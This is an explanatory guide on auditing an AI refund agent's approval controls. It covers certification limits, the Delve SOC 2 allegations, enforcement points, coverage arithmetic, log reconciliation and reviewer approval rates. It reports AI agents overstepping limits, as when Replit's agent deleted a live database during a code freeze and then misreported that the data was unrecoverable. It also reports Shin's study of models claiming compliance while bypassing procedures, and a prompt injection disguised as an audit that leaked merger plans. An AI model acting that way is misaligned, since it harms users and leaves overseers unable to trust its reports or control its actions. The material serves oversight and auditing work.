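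Companies can now get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Like the other two, it concerns the management system, meaning whether the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own policies. A retailer could meet it and still run an agent that can pay a $4,000 refund without approval. Because agent rules can change in an afternoon, the auditor should check how old the certificate is. The auditor should also ask whether any of the vendor's customers check on it between certifications, since that was one of the things that separated real from nominal compliance in China.

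### SOC 2 reports

The most detailed document in the retailer's folder is the vendor's SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. A SOC 2 report is the usual way for a US software company to show business customers that it protects their data. Certified public accountants examine the company's controls under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, SOC reports give customers independent assurance that controls are suitably designed and operating effectively.

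A Type I audit report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated throughout a period, often between three months and a year. If a vendor switched on a refund check on March 1 and switched it off on March 2, a Type I report dated March 1 could be accurate. A Type II report for the whole spring should reveal the problem, provided the auditor tested that check.

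The proviso matters because different people write different parts of the report. The company describes its own system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor writes the overall opinion and the tests and results for each listed control. If a protection appears only in the company's description, the auditor may never have tested it. The retailer's auditor should therefore look for the approval rule in the list of tests. The vendor may have an excellent report on passwords and backups that doesn't cover refunds.

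The company usually pays its own auditor. Some auditors also have business arrangements with the makers of SOC 2 software, and the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) treats these arrangements as an ethics risk.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. It promised to cut the process from the usual months to days. In March 2026 a former customer, working with people at other client companies, accused Delve of selling fake compliance. The group had copies of draft reports from a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public.

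DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, of which 259 were Type II. The main allegations were these:

- The same sentence about endpoint security appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. It belonged to the system description, where each company is supposed to describe its own protections.
- Some customers had not yet supplied their signature, company description or network diagram, but their drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results.
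- All 259 Type II reports contained the conclusion that the incident-response control could not be tested because no security incident had been reported. All 259 also recorded no significant change in key people or their roles, and no customer who had left. The periods under review lasted about three months.
- Delve gave customers ready-made minutes for board meetings that had not taken place.

Smaller errors supported the same conclusion. Someone had typed "sdf" into the company-name field of the spreadsheet, apparently as a test, and it appeared in a finished draft. One report had one audit firm's cover and another firm's license number.

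DeepDelver also said that new Delve customers could publish a "trust page", a public web page showing their security measures, that listed controls as completed before they had done any work. If that is right, a reader could not tell from the page whether a company had the controls, so trust pages belong in the bottom row of the table above.

Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it does not issue audit reports. It said its software collects evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit, and independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Delve also said that the templates came from the auditors and that some overlap is to be expected because many companies adopt the same standard controls. It called the pre-filled minutes a starting point that customers are responsible for correcting.

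The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that in a video on April 3, the founders blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" and a malicious actor who they said was not a whistleblower. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one founder described as parting ways.

Delve's point about standard controls reasonably explains why two companies' reports might describe a shared requirement, such as strong passwords, in the same words, but not why their test results would match, since those should depend on what the auditor found at each company. One customer in the leak had replaced the standard system description with a detailed one of its own. According to DeepDelver, that customer's report still had the same controls and auditor's conclusions as the rest.

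The argument that these were only drafts is harder to judge from outside. Writing conclusions in advance would do less harm if the auditors then tested everything and rewrote whatever the tests didn't support. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the published versions and found that the only change in the text was a digital signature. The auditors could in principle have done the tests and found every prewritten conclusion correct. Their working papers would show whether they did, but those papers are not public.

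DeepDelver is anonymous, has a grievance, and admits that its own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate. But anyone can search the leaked files and check the counts of repeated sentences without trusting the author. The claims about what the founders and auditors knew or intended are much less certain.

The dispute reached court after a data breach. In late March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library, and Mercor, an AI recruiting startup, then disclosed that it had lost data. LiteLLM's developer had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. A proposed class action in a federal court in Texas, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, names Mercor, LiteLLM's developer and Delve as defendants and alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. ComplianceHub (2026), which reviewed the lawsuits that spring, described the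 allegations as unproven and noted that no defendant had been found liable. The breach itself is poor evidence about the certificates, because attackers also breach companies whose reports are genuine.

### Could nothing have happened at 259 companies?

The statement about key staff is the most useful one in the leak, because an outsider can check whether it is plausible without access to any of the companies.

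If each of the 259 companies had a 10% chance of a significant change in key people or roles during its three months, the chance that none of them had one would be 0.9^259, or about 1.4 in a trillion.

Perhaps 10% is too high, since the companies were small and the auditors may have had a narrow idea of what counts as significant. At 2%, the chance of a completely quiet quarter is still only about 0.5%. For that chance to reach 50%, the rate would have to fall to roughly one company in 370, which is lower than the rate at which startups change their senior staff.

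The calculation assumes that the companies were independent. A hiring freeze across the industry could make the changes rarer everywhere at once, which would make the true chance higher than the formula gives. But it is hard to think of a link strong enough to raise the chance from 1.4 in a trillion to something plausible.

The same reasoning is much weaker for security incidents. If each company had a 1% chance of reporting one in three months, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 did. DeepDelver did not rule this out either. The wording is stronger evidence than the odds here, because the sentence was missing the same verb in every report. Even if no company had an incident, the auditors' conclusions were not written separately.

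None of this shows who wrote the sentence. Delve may have written it, or it may have come from an audit firm's template that Delve used, as Delve maintains. Who wrote it hardly matters to someone relying on the report. If the statement about staff changes would have appeared whatever had happened at the customer's company, it is not evidence that anybody checked. It also doesn't show that the customer's controls were bad. Some of the 259 companies may have had excellent security, and their reports would have read the same.

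### What AI companies disclose

Outsiders often have no audit report on an AI agent and must rely on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 agents in use. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23 of the agents.

Some developers publish safety tests of the underlying model but not of the agent they built on it. Those tests are of limited help to the retailer's auditor, because a model that declines to discuss fraud in conversation may behave differently when it has a payment tool and many impatient customers to serve.

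The 25 of 30 developers that published no safety test results may still have run tests and kept the results private, to avoid bad publicity or because nobody asked. Suppose, again for illustration, that developers who run no tests never publish any, and that 60% of those who do run tests publish nothing either. Finding no published results should then lower the estimated probability that a developer ran tests from 50% to about 38%. The missing certificate in the earlier example was stronger evidence, lowering the probability of a working control to 20%, because almost every company with a working control had a certificate. A missing document can also have a legal explanation. An employer that posts no audit under New York City's hiring-tool law may have decided that the law doesn't cover it.

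Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had signed up to eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as safety testing and security, which the White House first announced in 2023. The researchers scored each company on its publicly disclosed behavior. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%.

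The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that earned points. The company may have poor security, or it may have good security that it hasn't disclosed. Silence is easier to excuse on this commitment than on the others, because a company may not want to describe its defenses to thieves.

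A high score, by contrast, can overstate what a company does, because it can be earned by describing a practice well, and the researchers could not check from outside whether staff followed the practice. The scores are best read as a measure of how much an outsider can find out, and by that measure they are rather discouraging.

An auditor with a right to see internal documents can ask for the test results. If the developer still can't produce any after two weeks, that is a much worse sign than publishing none.

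### Checks that help to separate real documents from empty ones

Most of a company's documents about its controls would exist whether or not the controls worked. A few features of documents are harder to produce without doing the work the documents describe, and an auditor can look for these features before testing the controls.

Reused text is the quickest problem to find. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance for peer reviewers, accountants who inspect the work of other audit firms. Reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, so a reviewer who suspects a problem may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners in the firm and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures suggest that the firm didn't adapt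 its work to the client. The guidance calls work that falls short of professional standards in this way "nonconforming". The article does not mention Delve.

The auditor of an agent control can do much the same by asking the vendor's audit firm for a few other reports with the names removed. Different vendors' reports can reasonably list the same controls, but identical results are cause for concern, as are sample sizes that don't fit the company's size. If the firm reported checking 25 new hires at both a vendor with 12 employees and a vendor with 1,200, someone probably copied the number.

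Dates can also show that someone wrote a conclusion before the evidence for it was complete. This would be a concern if the vendor's report covers January to March but the file history shows that someone filled in the results on February 10. There could be an innocent explanation, such as an early draft that the auditor later rewrote, but the auditor should be able to see those changes. The same article says peer reviewers should consider whether an engagement's timeline is reasonable, and the AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists the hours spent on SOC 2 work as a risk factor.

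Showing that reports are implausibly uniform takes more material. An event that should appear in 10% of reports would be missing from all five in a set of five about 59% of the time, so its absence is weak evidence. It takes 29 reports to bring that chance below 5%. An auditor visiting one retailer will rarely have so many, but an insurer, a regulator or a large company that collects reports from all its suppliers might have hundreds, enough to notice if none of them ever records a change of staff.

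Finally, the auditor should look for exceptions, which are cases where a control did not operate as described. A control that depends on people will have some. For example, the retailer's refund reviewer goes on vacation, the replacement can't log in until noon, and a supervisor releases nine refunds to clear the queue. If a year of monthly sign-off sheets records no exceptions, either the retailer was unusually lucky or nobody recorded them. DeepDelver recalled being told, apparently as reassurance from Delve's staff, that no Delve customer had ever failed an audit and that auditors had never flagged an issue.

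For AI agents, uniform results are more suspicious in a human approval step than in an automatic limit. Payment software that rejects every refund without an approval code will do so in the same way thousands of times a month, so its record should be spotless if it works. But even an automatic limit's records should show some problems over a year, such as an outage or an emergency override.

Companies that know auditors like to see exceptions can add a harmless one, but its consequences are harder to fake. A real exception usually leaves behind a ticket, an email complaining about it, and a change to a setting or schedule, all with consistent dates.

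Some of the businesses that DeepDelver's company wanted to sell to ticked a box when they saw its SOC 2 report and asked nothing more. Others wanted to see the latest risk assessment and the report of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The company had never had a penetration test done, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

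## Tracing a written rule to the action it is meant to stop

After a morning reading the documents, the auditor still doesn't know what would stop the retailer's agent from paying a $4,000 refund without approval. The auditor then traces the approval rule from the policy into the software to find its *enforcement point*, if there is one. An enforcement point is the place in a system or workflow where something can block the action.

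Financial auditors call this kind of tracing a walkthrough. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, describes it in *AS 2201*. The auditor follows a transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the financial records, using the same documents and technology as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks staff what they think the procedure requires. A walkthrough of an agent rule also needs to cover each route the agent could take, because an agent may have several ways to do the same thing and can choose among them. Following a single refund could miss a route where the rule isn't enforced.

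### From the policy to the payment

The auditor first restates the rule as a condition that is either true or false of each action. If the staff can't agree on such a condition, nobody can know whether the software enforces the rule. For example, "A person must approve refunds above $500" leaves unclear whether store credit counts as a refund, whether two $450 payments for the same order need approval, and whether approval can come the next day. The auditor and the finance manager might agree instead that no customer receives more than $500 in money or credit for one order unless a named employee has approved the amount beforehand.

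The auditor next lists every tool and account through which the agent could break the condition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls the range of actions open to an agent its "action-space". IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates tools that only read data from tools that can change it, and only the second group matters for refunds. If the agent operates a computer and browser directly, as a person would, a list of tools is not much use, and the auditor should instead list what the agent's login permits.

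The team that runs the agent will usually offer its own list, which may be incomplete because teams forget old connections and some avoid the approval process. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reported on interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives. Some teams stop asking for approval if a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

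It is safer for the auditor to start with last month's ledger and trace every credit above $500 to the account and tool that produced it. The auditor can do this even though the vendor refuses to share the agent's logs, because the ledger belongs to the retailer.

Suppose the ledger shows 2,000 such refunds, of which 1,640 went through the ordinary refund tool and its approval step. The other 360 went through a bulk-credit tool that the retailer had built to compensate many customers at once after failed deliveries, connected to the agent during a winter storm, and never disconnected. The agent's login also gives it access to a gift-card tool, which it has not yet used for large amounts.

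For each route, the auditor then records what could block an unapproved refund, who can change or switch off the block, and whether anyone would know.

| Route | Refunds above $500 last month | What blocks an unapproved one | Who can change that | Would anyone know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | 1,640 | Payment software rejects it without an approval code | Two payment engineers | Yes, finance gets an alert |
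| Bulk-credit tool | 360 | Nothing outside the agent | The vendor, by editing the agent's instructions | No |
| Gift-card tool | 0 | A limit of $200 per card, but none on the number of cards | Any store manager | Only at the quarterly review |

The last two columns are easy to neglect. Under *AS 2201*, auditors generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, but only if the company also has good controls over its technology, including over who can alter the program. The auditor should also check whether the agent's own account can edit the $500 setting.

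### Why another instruction may not help

The retailer's easiest and quickest response to the 360 refunds would be to add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it never to use the bulk-credit tool for large amounts. Whether that would close the gap depends on how reliably the agent follows instructions.

An instruction, unlike a limit enforced in software, has no effect if the model disregards it. The model also reads the instruction along with everything else, including the customer's messages. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls reliance on instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. The paper accepts prompts as a way to guide a model, but not as enforcement when a hard mechanism is available.

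*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production agent products and found that 5 depended on the model obeying its prompt. Developers' rules tended to go to software that applies them mechanically, while end users' rules mostly stayed as text for the model. A customer-service manager who types a new rule into a settings page may therefore have written only an instruction to the model, even if the page looks like a control panel.

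You can quickly tell the two apart by checking where the number 500 is stored. If it is in the payment software's configuration, the software probably enforces the limit. If it is in the agent's prompt, it is an instruction. It may also be in a tool's description ("use for refunds under $500"), which looks technical but is still only text for the model to read.

### The Compliance Gap study

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measured how far models' promises about how they will work depart from what they then do. The study covered 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models from 2024 and 2025. In the main experiment, a model had to check 50 files. It could open them one at a time, or use a batch tool that handled them all at once. Shin compared two things:

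- **Verbal compliance** was the share of sessions in which the model's text claimed that it was following the required procedure.
- **Actual compliance** came from the log of the model's tool calls, mainly the share of files it had opened individually.

The compliance gap is the rate at which a model says it will follow a procedure minus the rate at which it does. Under the default prompt, none of the six models opened files individually, as the procedure required, in any of 60 sessions, although they claimed to follow it at least 90% of the time overall. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and bypassed it in all ten, a gap of 100 percentage points.

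The headline result of 0% needs caution because Shin gives the default prompt only as "check these files" and does not print the full wording, so it is unclear how plainly the models had been told to avoid the batch tool. When the prompt included "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini opened 100% of the files individually, Gemini 2.5 Flash 93%, Mistral Small 90%, Llama 3.3 10% and GPT-4o none. Mentioning a next-day deadline also raised three models from 0% to 100%. This is odd, since a deadline is a reason to take the shortcut, and it suggests that small changes in wording greatly affect the results.

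Compliance also depended on the task. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when asked to. But when they had to find and mask personal information before analyzing a file, they followed the sequence in only 4% of sessions, even though no batch tool was available. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards good text without observing actions. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments can't confirm it because they did not vary how the large models were trained.

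Two other experiments by Shin are relevant to the retailer. In one, Shin placed the same instructions in different positions. Compliance was lowest, at 26%, when they were in a tool's description, and reached 65% when they were repeated in several places. In the other, Shin removed the batch tool, and average compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 reached only 24%. Disconnecting the retailer's bulk-credit tool would be the equivalent change, since it limits the agent's permissions rather than giving it an instruction.

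An auditor may not be able to tell from an agent's text alone whether it followed a procedure. Nine people who saw only the models' text tried to judge which sessions had followed the procedure, and by majority vote they recognized none of the 15 that had. They were not experts, however. Shin offers a proof that no reader of the text alone could do this reliably, but the proof assumes that whatever the text doesn't predict about the model's behavior is independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The advice to check the log of tool calls is sound even without the proof.

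The study has one author, used only five to ten sessions for each combination of model and prompt, and didn't test payments. Newer models may well do better. The study therefore can't provide a failure rate for the retailer's agent. But if compliance with the same few words can range from 0% to 100% depending on the model, results from one model are weak evidence about another, and the auditor has to test the instruction again whenever the vendor changes the model.

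### Enforcement outside the model

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on work much closer to the retailer's. They built a monitor that checks each action, and the events that led up to it, against formal rules before the action happens. The monitor doesn't depend on the model to recognize an attack or remember a policy. For example, a rule can stop an agent from emailing anyone outside the company if it has read both an untrusted document and a confidential file.

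Three models handled simulated airline and retail customers with and without the monitor, and had the company's written policy in both conditions. The monitor blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and in 72 of the 342 retail ones, over four attempts at each. So in more than a fifth of the combinations, an agent that had the written policy tried something that the formal version of the policy prohibited. Some of those blocks may have been due to errors in translating the policy.

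With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. One of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks with the monitor than without it. These figures measure completed tasks, not violations.

A smaller experiment compared how well the monitor and a prompt instruction resisted an attack. Hidden text in a document was disguised as a mandatory compliance audit and asked for secret merger plans. An agent prompted not to leak information sent the plans in all five trials. With the monitor, the attack failed every time. Five trials are few, but the risk is relevant to a refund agent, which reads text from strangers all day, some of whom may try to trick it into paying them.

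Enforcement outside the model has limits too. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect, the facts the monitor receives are true, and the formal rule matches what the company meant. The first condition fails at the bulk-credit tool. The third could fail anywhere, and *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a way to turn written policies into automatic checks, warns that an enforcement layer without judgment will apply a flawed policy exactly as written. For example, a limit on each payment, even if perfectly enforced, would not stop an agent from splitting a refund into two payments that are each under the limit.

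Many rules also depend on what happened in a conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the examples of whether a customer explicitly confirmed a booking and whether the agent offered insurance and got an answer. Simple checks on the details of an action, such as the size of a payment, can't settle these. *PolicyGuard* has a second model read the conversation and block the action if a required step is missing. An auditor should count this as an enforcement point because it can stop the agent, but shouldn't count it as reliable until someone has measured how often the second model is wrong.

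### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the chief executive of SaaStr.AI. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that Lemkin had given clear instructions and that the agent didn't ask for confirmation.

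The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that he recovered it. The app was only a demonstration, but it held real data, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported the detail that matters most for a walkthrough. Replit was using the same database for previewing, testing and live operation. An agent that needed to change data while testing could therefore change live data as well, and the freeze seems to have depended on the agent's cooperation.

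Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. The separation was the most important change because the system now enforces a rule that the agent had been given in conversation. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent can no longer modify the live database.

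An agent could still change the live database indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes to the structure of the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. If an agent deleted a table in development and the user published without checking, the table would be deleted from the live database too. The user who publishes is the enforcement point on that route. That is a reasonable design, but an auditor who stopped at "the agent can't modify the live database" would have missed it.

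### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of relevant actions that pass through the enforcement point. At the retailer, it is 1,640 out of 2,000, or 82%.

Coverage sets a ceiling on what the approval step can achieve. If violations are spread evenly across the routes, then:

**share of violations stopped = coverage × share caught at the enforcement point**

Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of the wrongful refunds that reach the approval step, a figure the auditor would have to get from testing. The control then stops 0.82 × 0.70, or about 57%, of all wrongful refunds above $500. Training the reviewer to catch 80% would raise that to about 66%. Sending the bulk credits through the same reviewer would raise it to 70% without any training, provided the reviewer can keep up with 360 more refunds a month. As long as bulk credits bypass the reviewer, even a perfect reviewer could stop no more than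 82%.

Violations may not be spread evenly. An agent whose request is rejected by the refund tool may try another tool, and customers may learn that complaints about failed deliveries bring quick credits. If half of all wrongful refunds went through the bulk-credit tool, the approval step would cover only the other half, and the share stopped would fall from 57% to 35%. If nearly all the bulk credits were proper compensation for the storm, the share stopped would be higher than 57%. The auditor should therefore replace coverage in the formula with the share of violations that reach the enforcement point. Estimating that share requires opening some of the 360 orders, and a random sample of 60 would take five hours at five minutes each.

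Counting refunds can also overstate how much of the money is reviewed. If the 1,640 reviewed refunds averaged $700 and the other 360 averaged $2,000, the approval step would cover 82% of the refunds but only 61% of the money.

### What guidance on agents asks for

IMDA's framework comes close to describing the retailer's rule. At one of its levels of human involvement, the agent works alone except at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The framework counts an action as unauthorized if company policy required the agent to get human approval and the agent didn't. It also advises companies to limit which tools an agent can reach, test whether the agent follows policy before deployment, and regularly audit whether human oversight still works. IMDA updated the framework in May 2026, adding case studies and practices for agents supplied by third parties,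 according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

The AWS report that Markovic describes recommends setting security limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules." AWS sells infrastructure in which companies would set such limits, but the experiments by Palumbo and colleagues also support this advice.

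The retailer could cite its approval step as evidence that it follows this guidance, and it would be right about 1,640 refunds. The auditor should also ask for the table of routes.

### From asking to re-performing

Not every entry in that table deserves the same trust. *AS 2201* ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most. For the approval code in the refund tool, they would look like this:

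1. **Inquiry:** an engineer tells the auditor that the payment software rejects refunds without a code.
2. **Observation:** the auditor watches the reviewer work through the queue for a morning.
3. **Inspection:** the auditor reads the software's settings and the history of changes to them.
4. **Re-performance:** the auditor carries out the check independently, for instance by submitting an unapproved $501 refund to a test copy of the payment system.

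Inquiry alone is never enough to show that a control works. Asking the agent whether it always gets approval is also inquiry, and probably gives weaker evidence than asking the engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the procedure in all ten of Shin's default sessions, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether its user could restore the data.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides security control assessments in a similar way. Assessors *examine* documents, settings and records, *interview* staff, and *test* a control by exercising it and comparing what happens with what should happen.

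One successful re-performance proves much more about software than about a person, because a reviewer who catches one bad refund may miss the next. A payment system that rejects the $501 refund should keep rejecting it until somebody changes the system, so the auditor needs both the test and the change history.

When a control is a human review, the auditor has to inspect what the reviewer did to find and investigate problems, not just the sign-off. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US organization for the auditing profession, warns that confirming a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. At the retailer, the auditor needs to check whether the reviewer opened the order before approving it.

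Less evidence is needed to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. *AS 2201* allows for occasional deviations in a control that works, so one missed approval would not be enough to show that the control is failing. But if 360 unapproved refunds went through in a month, all by the same route, the auditor can report without further testing that the rule does not cover the bulk-credit tool.

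## Reading the records of approvals, exceptions and incidents

Submitting an unapproved $501 refund can show that the payment software rejects it today. To learn what happened on other days, the auditor has to read the records. The records may be incomplete, and their entries can be ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may have spent five minutes on an order marked "approved" or never opened it.

### Checking the log against a record the agent doesn't write

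An auditor can't tell from an agent's log alone what is missing from it, so they need a second record that another system keeps. For refunds, that is the payment ledger. For an agent that sends email, it could be the mail server's records.

Suppose the vendor finally hands over the agent's log for the month in which the ledger showed 2,000 refunds above $500. The auditor matches the two lists by order number and amount:

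- 1,930 refunds appear in both.
- 70 appear only in the ledger.
- 6 appear only in the log.

The six may be payments that failed after the agent had recorded them, which mostly affects those customers. The 70 are more serious because they mean the log misses 3.5% of the large refunds. Their pattern matters more than their number. If 66 of them fell on one Saturday, the logging service probably went down that day. If all 70 went through the bulk-credit tool, the log doesn't fully cover that tool, and next month's log will have the same gap.

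The auditor should also check that each approval was recorded before the payment. Forty approvals recorded a few minutes after the money left would suggest that someone is filling in the paperwork afterwards. The gap could also come from two computers' clocks disagreeing, but then it should be about the same every time.

Agents can make innocent mistakes in their own records. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents did research to a deadline. In three of them, the software condensed the agent's conversation partway through, and the agent then treated an old message telling it to resume work as new and pushed its deadline back, in one case by 260 seconds. The researchers took all their times from separate management records rather than from the agents' own. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent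 Do It?*, and 62.6% expressed doubt about what agents claimed to be doing.

It is better to record an agent's actions from outside the agent. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a recorder that captures the agent's tool calls and ignores its description of them. If the history behind an action is incomplete, the system returns "unknown" instead of "allowed". An auditor can check whether a company's logs also show where records are missing. A log that marks the period from 2:10 to 3:45 as missing deserves more trust than one that goes from entry to entry without marking any gaps.

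### Approvals without review

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had detailed records of its reviewers' work. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

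Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

An auditor could have spotted this without timing the reviews. According to ProPublica, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. An auditor can do the same calculation for any approval queue, as long as they know how many people share it.

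These figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported that, according to a congressional committee chair, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials, and about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. But prior authorization is a different process from the batch denials, and people tend to appeal decisions they think are mistaken.

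Agreeing with the computer is the easiest choice both for Cigna's doctors, who confirmed refusals, and for the retailer's reviewers, who confirm payments. Many laws and policies assume that people will do better. A 2022 review of 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms concluded that people seem unable to provide that oversight, and argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and help to legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms. Such oversight is very close to ceremonial adoption, although the reviewer may be trying hard.

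The best data on approving agents' actions come from coding, where users approve what their own agents do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

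Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own automated reviewer, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work because the projects were not their own. Still, developers would have to be much more careful than the testers for the result to be reassuring.

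People's own accounts are slightly more favorable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and didn't read anything.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them outside what the user had asked for. One group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and mostly chose "ask". In that group, 148 out-of-scope actions went through, and a person had approved 133 of them, so an auditor reading the records would find a human approval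 for about nine in ten violations.

Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, which can be a reasonable way to supervise. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the increase is weak evidence that experienced users would catch a dangerous action.

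### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Suppose that in a later month, the retailer's refund tool sends its reviewers 1,640 requests. They approve 1,591, or 97%, and reject 49.

If 3% of the requests are improper, or about 49, perfect reviewers and reviewers who rejected 49 requests at random would both have a 97% approval rate. The perfect reviewers would reject exactly the improper requests. The random ones would catch only one or two of them, since 3% of 49 is about 1.5. They would approve the other 47 or 48 and refuse as many customers who deserved their money.

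In general:

**rejection rate = (share improper × share of those caught) + (share proper × share of those wrongly rejected)**

The auditor knows only the left side. Several very different situations produce the same 3%:

| Requests that are improper | Improper requests caught | Proper requests wrongly rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 3% |

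Approval rates are ambiguous in real systems too. OpenAI's coding agent can send risky actions to a separate agent for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI but denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Claude Code's users approve slightly fewer requests, yet Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The two companies used different test cases, so the catch rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that it's hard to see a high approval rate as evidence of careless review. Setting a target for rejections would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting requests at random.

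The quickest way to learn more is to read the 49 rejected requests, which takes about four hours at five minutes each. If the reviewers are perfect, all 49 requests will be improper. If they reject at random, only one or two will be. Even a sloppy reading should reveal a difference that large.

The auditor also needs a random sample of approvals, because the rejections don't show how many improper refunds the reviewers approved. If the reviewers were rejecting at random, about 3% of the approved refunds would be improper, and a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Finding none would be good evidence against random rejection, but it wouldn't show that the reviewers catch every improper refund. Planting known violations in the queue would measure more directly how many they catch.

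### Four signs of real review

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies track approvals per hour, how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they escalate or override, and each reviewer's workload. It also says reviewers need the authority to stop an agent. These measures are useful, but a worrying result on any of them can have an innocent explanation.

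| What the auditor finds | Why it is worrying | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
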